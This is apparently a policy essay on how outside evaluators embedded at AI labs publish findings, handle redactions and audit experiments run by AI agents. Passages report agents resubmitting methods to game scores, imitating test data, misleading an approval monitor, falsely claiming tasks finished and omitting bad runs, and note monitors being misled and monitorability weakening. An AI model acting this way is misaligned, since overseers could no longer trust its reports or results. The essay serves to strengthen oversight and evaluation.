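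## Deciding what evaluators inside AI labs may publish

Minimum counts and dominance rules would let reviewers publish a table that reveals the lab's best training setting, but would block evidence that competitors couldn't use. For example, reviewers might find a transcript in which an agent writes that it will leave a run out of its summary because deceptive answers went up. The transcript describes one run, so it would fail a minimum count of 10. But if the reviewers redacted the name of the setting, the transcript would reveal almost nothing about the method to competitors and would still show readers that at least one agent knowingly dropped a bad result, which a table of averages couldn't show.

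Evaluators have already had to leave out extracts like this. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 omitted some of the longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and some background to an interim report. When readers asked what was missing, Sato explained the omissions on METR's behalf and said that none of them affected the conclusions. Readers could not check this, but they at least knew what kind of material was missing.

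### Judging what a competitor would gain

One alternative to counting is to estimate how much work a passage would save a competitor. In the running example, a competitor starting from nothing would need 200 runs for each of the 20 training settings, or 4,000 in total. If the reviewers name the winning setting, the competitor needs only 200 runs to confirm it and saves 95% of the work. If they write only that the winner is one of five settings that change the training data, the competitor needs 1,000 runs and saves 75%.

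In a third version, the reviewers could report that a single setting accounts for the whole improvement but not name it. A competitor that doesn't know the list of 20 would save very little, although it would learn that the search is worth making. This version is also enough to make the reviewers' main point, that the result depends on one setting.

These estimates would be much rougher than a count of firms. A competitor may already have tried the setting, in which case publishing it does the lab no harm, or may have other information that makes a vague hint valuable. The people best able to judge this mostly work at the labs and have a stake in the answer.

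The purpose of the know-how also matters. The method in the example makes models less deceptive, so if a competitor copied it, the lab would lose an advantage but the competitor's customers would get a more honest model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies need to understand each other's safety practices in enough detail to reproduce them. Sharing such details privately with a competitor is socially and legally hard, so companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. A rule that let labs remove anything useful to a competitor would keep these details secret.

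A method that makes models more capable in general is a harder case, because publishing it could speed up AI development everywhere, including at companies with weaker safeguards. The most important redactions of 2026 concerned evidence about such methods.

### The Anthropic–METR arrangement

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, under terms that gave the company more control. For a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR read the full and redacted drafts, and its review covered the redactions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the company approved the non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

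Anthropic kept stronger powers over a short review of its August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication and redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, though they made minor changes after Anthropic commented. The unused veto may still have influenced the review, because reviewers who know a company can stop their report may write it more gently.

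On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff company equipment, workspace in its offices, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. They became embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff.

METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require METR to redact confidential passages, but only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

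METR's right to comment on redactions gives Anthropic a reason to use them sparingly. If Anthropic removed a passage because it was embarrassing, METR could say that the passage contained nothing confidential. But METR could not show the passage to readers, who would have to decide which organisation to believe.

Anthropic had few precedents to follow. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published a month earlier, acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

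### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones, AI could improve faster than people can check that it is safe.

METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

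Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the dates on which models became available to most employees. METR received more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

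Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other parts of the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

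METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the rate of improvement had doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause.

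In informal polls, employees gave much more dramatic estimates, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes the code for an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the training run. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

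Access to private documents also let METR correct the impression given by a public one. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

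METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody could have compared the two versions from the public report alone.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. This may be because the work had begun two months before the announcement.

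METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered for the conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The redactions matter because a reader who saw only the published range, 1.1 to 2.9, could believe that Anthropic had barely accelerated or that it had nearly tripled its pace. METR's team settled on about two partly because of evidence that readers can't see. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently. In METR's view, readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

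Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid speeding up other developers. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish conceded that removing details would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but he thought the details had commercial value and that competitors could have learned from them how to speed up their own research.

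This argument is stronger here than it would be for most reviews. METR was studying how a company speeds up its research, so the best evidence about the speed-up was likely to include information about how to achieve it. If faster AI development is dangerous, the public also has some interest in keeping that information from spreading. But readers cannot judge how much of the removed material would have helped a competitor, and METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

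Brinsa objects mainly to the timing of disclosure. If AI helps build its own successors, the time between an advance inside a company and its disclosure is when outsiders could still influence what happens. A late report that omits most of its evidence gives them little to act on.

The Census Bureau's fast procedure similarly gives readers the answer without the figures behind it, because the Bureau releases only the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant. But an economist who uses that procedure can normally request the full estimates later and publish them once they pass review, while METR's readers can't expect a comparable second stage.

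Lighter redactions might have been possible for some of the evidence. For instance, if an internal measure showed research running 2.3 times faster, METR could report that one hidden measure gave a figure between 1.5 and 3 and that METR weighted it heavily. A competitor would learn little about Anthropic's methods, but other researchers could at least check whether METR's hidden and published evidence together supported an answer of about two.

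### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces agreements with four outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope instead of having general access to the company.

| Assessor | Subject | Agreed scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, in two stages |
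| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks at OpenAI's offices |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

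In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test the systems that monitor the company's models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises independent findings for both the company and the public.

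The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research has described its terms in the most detail, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact material, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge.

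Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Without this right, readers might take a lack of bad findings as a sign that nothing is wrong. If Apollo never saw the records of internal use, for example, a report that mentions no sabotage would be very weak evidence that none occurred.

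Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at the lab in the running example told a reviewer that the agents routinely discarded runs in which deception rose. Under Apollo's terms, the reviewer could publish this if the reviewer could confirm it from the logs. If the logs were missing, the reviewer could publish it only if the lab formally attested to it. If the lab declined, the reviewer could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

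Interviews are often the only evidence of things nobody wrote down, such as pressure to finish a safety test before a release date. A lab could fairly argue that an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and that a formal statement is more reliable than a casual remark. But the lab has the least reason to formally confirm the most embarrassing remarks.

Several AI safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in September that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. Mowshowitz considers all four assessors good choices and welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's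 part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

By early December, Apollo, one of the assessors, was also complaining. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo could say so publicly while the pilot was still running, which suggests that its right to explain its limits has some practical value, although the right did not give it the missing access.

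OpenAI says assessors receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. It says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, since the accord asked for less than Altman had promised. A narrow scope also helps protect the company's secrets, because a team that studies one training run can reveal little about the others.

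Anthropic gave METR wide access and then removed much of the evidence from the report, whereas OpenAI limits more of what assessors see. Limiting access can do more damage to a review than cutting evidence from the report, because evaluators can at least tell readers about evidence they saw and had to leave out, but may never learn of a flaw in records the company did not show them.

### Rules that labs could borrow from statistical agencies

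The agencies' numerical limits do little to protect know-how, but their procedures for making and reviewing decisions could help. The table compares those procedures with the reported terms of the 2026 agreements.

| Procedure | Statistical agencies | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Limits for each kind of statistic, with grounds for exceptions | Narrow categories fixed beforehand, but any non-public information in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable (Apollo) |
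| Second checker | Two people at ONS review every output | None reported | None reported |
| Record of decisions | Researchers submit written requests and reasons | METR can disclose redactions and say whether findings depend on them | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions and refused attestations |
| Time limits | UK panel members have five working days to answer on a project | None reported | Periods for publication and disclosure |
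| Appeal | UK applicants can appeal over faulty procedure | None reported, but METR can object in public | A process for resolving disputes |

Written rules need a narrow definition of what counts as confidential. Almost everything embedded evaluators find is non-public at the time, so a lab that can redact "any non-public information" can redact almost any finding. OpenAI's promise not to redact a finding simply for being unfavourable is better, but it still allows OpenAI to redact an unfavourable finding that is also confidential.

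A more useful rule would set a default for each kind of information, as ONS does for each kind of statistic. In the running example, the names and exact values of training settings could stay secret by default, while the reviewers could always publish the rates of deceptive answers, the number of discarded runs and the rule for scoring refusals. Either side could argue for an exception. For instance, if the winning setting had added the test questions to the training data, the reviewers should be free to name that setting, because readers could not otherwise understand the flaw and no honest competitor would want to copy the setting.

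Green and colleagues suggest that a second checker at a data service should look only at results the first checker has approved. At an AI lab, it would make more sense for the second checker to review the refusals instead. The first checker will probably be a lab employee, whom colleagues will blame for a leaked secret but not for an unnecessary redaction. The second checker needs enough technical knowledge to judge whether a refused passage would help a competitor.

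The second checker should also read other evaluators' reports, to guard against differencing. OpenAI has four sets of assessors working on related subjects. The company can compare all their drafts, but an assessor that has seen only its own can't check a claim by the company that passages from two drafts would be dangerous together.

A record of decisions would help readers detect lopsided redactions. Suppose reviewers collect ten pieces of evidence for a lab's claim and ten against it. The lab redacts two of the supporting pieces and seven of the opposing ones. It may have a good reason for each redaction, because explaining a flaw often requires more technical detail than reporting a success. But readers see eight pieces for the claim and only three against it. If the report states how many pieces the lab removed from each side, readers can tell that the full evidence was evenly split.

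METR's table of redacted evidence comes closest to such a record. It is useful that the evaluator wrote it, because a company might describe its own redactions more favourably. A fuller log could add the category the lab invoked, the date, the person who decided and whether the evaluator agreed. ONS researchers have to justify an exception in writing before a small count can be released, but in a lab review, the lab should have to justify each redaction.

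The lab should have a deadline for requesting redactions, perhaps ten working days, after which the evaluator may publish. Without one, the lab could delay a critical report by not answering. Green and colleagues' warning against generous promises applies here, because a lab with 60 days to respond would probably use most of them.

Delays after that should depend on the finding. If reviewers discovered a way to make the model help with a cyberattack, a few weeks' delay would give the lab time to fix the flaw before criminals read about it. That reason would not apply to a finding that refusals accounted for the fall in deceptive answers. During a delay, customers might be relying on the lab's claim, and the lab might replace the model before the report appeared.

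Redactions could also expire. A training setting that gives a lab an advantage today may be common knowledge in 18 months, and a measure of research speed from October 2026 will be of little use to competitors by 2028. The evaluator and the lab could reread the full report each year and restore whatever no longer needs protection. Readers would eventually learn whether the evaluator had interpreted the evidence well. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that this sort of check is one of the main benefits of publishing evidence, because companies then find it harder to choose friendly evaluators.

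Even when no lab objects, evaluators do not publish everything. Cotra notes that METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code. She thinks outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to form their own view of difficult scientific judgements.

The British appeal over project accreditation covers procedure and not the merits of a decision. An appeal that covered the merits would be more useful to evaluators, because disputes over redactions are usually entirely about the merits. Someone cleared to read the full report would have to decide whether the passage would help a competitor, and whether readers could assess the conclusion without it. Whether the lab should have the power to redact is a separate question, but if it does, an appeal could produce a compromise that neither side had proposed, such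 as publishing the discarded runs with the training setting redacted.

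## Reviewing experiments that AI systems produced

Reviewers of an AI lab have to decide whether to believe an existing finding, whereas an economist uses a research data centre to find out something new, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. In the running example, the reviewers want to know whether AI agents really cut a model's deceptive answers from 12% to 4%. To judge that, they need good records of the experiments, which the agents designed, ran and wrote up with little human work on each step. Data centres make visiting researchers follow strict rules about such records, but at a lab the organisation under review would have to follow them.

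### The records American researchers must leave

Under the handbook of the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, researchers must supply the program, the log (if the software produces one) and the output for every result they release. They must also document results that appear in internal Census Bureau memos or reports.

Researchers must also document each step from the first dataset to the last, naming every program and file. In a study of new firms, for instance, one program might remove duplicate records, another might match firms to their workers, and a third might produce the final table. Someone who doubted the table could rerun each program to find any error.

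The Bureau keeps the project's workspace on its system for two years after the project ends, then archives it on backup tape. It archives very large projects sooner. The Bureau can restore an archived project, for example when a journal asks for changes to a paper.

An AI lab could adopt most of these rules. It would also have to keep the exact version of each model, the test questions and the random seed of each run. Storage should be affordable. If each of the 4,000 runs left a 20-gigabyte model, the models would fill 80,000 gigabytes, which is not much for a company that trains large models. The two years should start when the lab publishes its claim, because outsiders don't know what to ask for before then.

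Good records make it possible to repeat an experiment, but the repeat will include any mistakes in the original method. For example, if the lab's scoring rule counts refusals as honest answers, rerunning the program will produce the same 4% figure every time.

### Technical reports that stay inside

Each American team writes a technical report on how its work benefits the Bureau. The report can contain confidential figures, so the full text stays in the secure system. Its title, authors, abstract and list of datasets go on a public website, where anyone can find and cite them. The full report describes the data, the findings and every step between them, and lists the folder that holds each file. Before accepting the report, a staff member checks that another researcher could follow it.

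This is a useful model for AI labs because it lets other people check evidence that nobody can publish. When Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, readers had to rely on METR's judgement. If a full report stayed inside the company, a second team of cleared reviewers could read the same evidence and say publicly whether they agreed with the conclusion, without revealing the evidence.

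In the running example, the internal report could name the winning training setting and list every run the agents discarded. The public abstract could state only that one setting accounts for the improvement. If the lab made a similar claim about its next model, new reviewers could start from the internal report instead of spending weeks rediscovering how the agents worked.

The main drawback is that each new reader could remember the training setting and pass it on. To reduce this risk, the lab could limit each report to people reviewing a related claim. At least two unconnected organisations should qualify, so that someone independent of the original reviewers can check their work.

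### An alignment study run by AI agents

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, shows what reviewers might have to check. In the study, AI agents did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, in small models with publicly available weights.

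For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests. The agents could see each other's results and code, so they could build on what had worked.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed:

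share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model answered honestly 60% of the time and a method raised this to 90%, the method closed 30 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across the tests. That mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not score well by excelling on one test and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

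Several of the safeguards would help an outside reviewer. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the text so that the agent could not revise it after seeing the result. One AI monitor read the code to check that the agent had not trained on the test questions or copied a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected methods whose description was wrong or incomplete. Chen and colleagues also kept one test hidden from the agents to find out whether the improvements carried over.

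The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For deception, the agents tried 163 methods, and the best closed 82% of the gap. On all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The later version dropped "Reliably" from the title and said that the methods "largely" preserved general ability, where the first version had said that they preserved it.

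Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the researchers worked on. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' performance.

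Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that imitated a test, and in eight they tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported method, although one resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard by chance.

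The monitoring caught 39 cheats but may have missed others. The agents, the monitor that approved their code and the final judge of suspected cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8. If that model tends to overlook a certain kind of shortcut, all three could have missed it. A reviewer with the records could test this by having a different company's model read them.

An earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gives more reason for caution. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the human authors reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

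The agents also found ways to cheat that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. For example, an agent could find the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether its score went up. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough, but the result shows why reviewers should ask whether a finding holds on the models that customers use.

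### How many logs to read

Checking one of the 4,000 logs in the running example against the code and results could easily take 30 minutes. At that rate, checking every log would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's full-time work. Even a team of six would need more than eight weeks, so the reviewers will probably check only a sample.

Suppose 40 of the runs are faulty, perhaps because an agent trained the model on some of the test questions. Each faulty log has a 97.5% chance of being left out of a random sample of 100 logs, so the chance that the sample includes none of the 40 is about 0.975⁴⁰, or 36%. The table gives the same calculation for other samples and for a problem that affects only five runs.

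| Logs read | Hours of work | Chance of missing all 40 faulty runs | Chance of missing all 5 faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 36% | 88% |
| 300 | 150 | 4% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 500 | Under 0.01% | 24% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 3% |

A sample of 300 is a sensible size for finding common problems. If all 300 logs are sound, the reviewers can be fairly confident that fewer than about 40 of the 4,000 are faulty. Sampling works poorly for very rare problems. If only five logs were faulty, reviewers who read half the logs would still have a 3% chance of missing all five.

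The reviewers should, however, read a larger share of the logs that matter most to the lab's claim. If 200 runs used the winning training setting, reading all their logs would take 100 hours. The reviewers could then sample 300 of the other 3,800 to see whether the agents treated the losing settings fairly. The whole job would take 250 hours, or about one week for a team of six.

Reviewers should also read the code that all the runs share. A bug in the program that scores answers would affect all 4,000 runs, and reading more logs may not make it easier to notice. One person could learn more about such a bug by reading the scoring program for two days than a team could by reading logs for a month.

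Small experiments can be faster to rerun than to read. Each method in the August study took about 30 minutes to train, so repeating the training for all 1,601 would take roughly 800 chip-hours, or just over four days on eight chips. Scoring the models would take additional time. A person would need 20 weeks to read the same number of logs. Rerunning would show whether the reported scores were real, but not whether an agent had trained on test questions, so the reviewers would still have to read some of the code.

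### Results that look good by chance

Agents that run thousands of experiments will also get many promising results by luck. If they compared 4,000 useless training methods with the original model, about 200 would show a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level. About 100 of these would seem to reduce deception, and the rest would seem to increase it. An agent that reported only the apparent reductions could write a convincing paper about methods that don't work.

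The best result will also look better than it is. If all 4,000 models truly deceived 12% of the time, each score on a test of 1,000 questions would typically be off by about one percentage point, and the lowest score would probably be a little over 8%. Chance could therefore easily explain a lab's claim to have reached 9%, but not a drop to 4%.

One remedy is to use a stricter threshold of 0.00125%, which is 5% divided by 4,000. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all the comparisons to about 5%. The fall from 120 deceptive answers to 40 would easily pass, but a fall from 120 to 90 would pass only the usual test. However, a strict threshold also rejects many small but real improvements.

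Repeating the promising experiments on new questions is often better. If 200 methods passed by luck, about ten would pass a second time and perhaps one a third time, while most methods with a large real effect would keep passing. The reviewers should write the new questions themselves, so that the agents could not have trained on them.

Either remedy requires the reviewers to know how many comparisons the agents made. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) shows how a paper can hide this. It examined two publicly available systems that carry out research and write it up. Both chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the final test, even when those experiments had done badly in training or earlier checks. Neither system trained on the test data, but selecting experiments by test score still inflates the reported results. Both also sometimes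 invented data or used only part of the data they received, without saying so in the paper.

### When the record may be misleading

Sampling works only if a reader who opens a faulty log notices the fault. If readers notice it half the time, the chance that a sample of 300 reveals none of the 40 faulty runs rises from 4% to about 22%. If they notice only one fault in five, the chance rises to about 55%.

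AI-written records may well be hard to read. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that errors in AI-made research will be harder to spot than human errors, even if the AI doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Developers train models partly on what people approve of, so training removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person would hardly think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

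Bowkis and colleagues also note that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten human teams each have a 10% chance of misjudging a new method. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. Ten copies of one AI agent might all be wrong almost 10% of the time, so their agreement would add very little. A lab that reports ten supporting experiments by copies of the same agent may have only one or two independent pieces of evidence.

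Agents sometimes also give false accounts of their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests of earlier models on coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Deliberate deception is even harder to catch. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors did little better than chance at recognising deliberately misleading research records. It also found that the best AI auditors probably did somewhat better, and that most alarms would be false if such records were rare.

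Reviewers should therefore rely as much as possible on records that the agents could not write or edit. Wen and colleagues kept important logs outside the agents' workspace, though only to stop the agents from deleting them by accident. A lab could do the same with the scoring program's list of submissions and the record of jobs run on the lab's chips. If the agents' report describes 4,000 runs but the scoring program received 4,300 submissions, reviewers should ask what happened to the other 300. The list would also show whether an agent kept submitting the same model or changed one answer at a time to find the correct ones.

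Frozen descriptions like those in Anthropic's August study are also useful because they show what an agent planned to test before it knew the result, though they don't show that the plan was honest. Rerunning an experiment gives stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the agent's account, and the reviewers can choose new questions and a new random seed. Proof that the right model answered would help reviewers with the final test, but it wouldn't help them work out why the agents dropped a run.

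Transcripts may also become less informative. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch AI agents misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The institute has tracked these properties in its tests of new models before release. A lab that wants outsiders to check its work in two years' time can't assume that an agent's written reasoning will be as revealing as it is now.

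### AI assistants as first readers

An AI assistant could read all 4,000 logs and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Labs already do something similar. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that they typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning.

The best evidence in favour comes from a system that keeps unusually tidy records. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from an AI-run astronomy project, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. The auditor's score reaches 1 only if it finds every false claim and flags no true ones. It scored 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with the report alone.

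Queen and colleagues also gave eight people one hour to find errors planted in a research paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the research records and an AI assistant to search them, and found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were tiny, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from the assistant and how much from the records. But the gap is large, and people without such help tend to miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

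Luo and colleagues likewise found that an AI auditor did little better than guessing when it had only the final paper, with 51% of its verdicts correct, compared with 74% when it had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives newer figures of 53.7% and 81.5%. An auditor that is wrong about one paper in five can still help people choose what to read first, but it shouldn't make the final decision.

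The way a lab organises its records affects whether audits catch errors in its reports. In the tests by Queen and colleagues, one altered report gave data coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the true number was in a separate file that the data summary referred to. Another altered report left out a warning that the researchers had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the change, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The American rule that researchers must leave a trail from the first dataset to the last would help AI readers as well as human ones.

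However, Queen and colleagues altered the reports but not the records. Their auditor had to notice that a report contradicted an accurate record, which is much easier than noticing that the record itself is misleading. An assistant can also be misled too easily. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a single misleading document changed research agents' conclusions in about half of the cases tested. A persuasive explanation in an agent's log could have the same effect on an AI reader. Reviewers could reduce this risk by showing the assistant only the code and automatic records at first, and the agent's explanations later.

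False alarms would also take up time. Suppose the assistant catches 80% of the 40 faulty runs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 32 faulty runs and 198 sound ones, so about one flag in seven would be right. People could check all 230 in 115 hours, compared with 2,000 hours to check every run. But eight faulty runs would remain among the logs the assistant had passed. If people also read a random 300 of those logs, they would have about an even chance of finding at least one faulty run.

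The reviewers would not know in advance that their assistant catches 80% of faults, but they could estimate the rate by planting errors in copies of 20 sound logs and counting how many it found. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, so the estimate would probably be too high. The reviewers should also use a different model from the one that ran the experiments. Software can check tables for small counts using fixed rules, but no list of rules covers every way an experiment can go wrong.

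An experiment can have important faults even when its records are accurate. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes AI agents that reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. The refusals in the running example are a problem of interpretation. The code follows the scoring rule, the logs are accurate, and the rate did fall to 4%. An assistant that checked only whether the report matched the records would find nothing wrong. A person reading the new model's answers would soon notice how often it refused. Reading all 1,000 answers would take about 17 hours at one minute each.

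## Who controls access when the lab is under review

The lab that claimed AI agents cut a model's deceptive answers from 12% to 4% would normally choose any outside reviewers of that claim and decide which logs they see and what they publish. The custodian of a research data centre makes much the same decisions, and people accept this for three reasons. The custodian keeps records secret mainly to protect the people and firms they describe. It usually has little to gain or lose from what researchers find. The law also limits what it may do. Anyone who wants AI labs to copy data centres has to show that these reasons also apply to a lab, which is at once the custodian, the owner of the secrets and the subject of the review.

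### Whom the secrecy protects

When ONS refuses to release a table, researchers can reasonably believe it is protecting someone else, while a lab that withholds a training method is mostly protecting itself. Companies are entitled to keep trade secrets, but that is a weaker reason to keep the public from learning whether a model deceives its users.

Labs sometimes withhold material to protect other people, but one file can mix several kinds of secret. A log might contain instructions for making the model more deceptive again, along with evidence that the agents discarded 40 bad runs. The lab could withhold the whole log as dangerous, even though only the instructions are.

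A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which already tests unreleased models, could judge such claims of danger by reading the log and deciding which lines would help an attacker. The lab would then have to justify withholding the other lines on commercial grounds alone.

### What the custodian could lose

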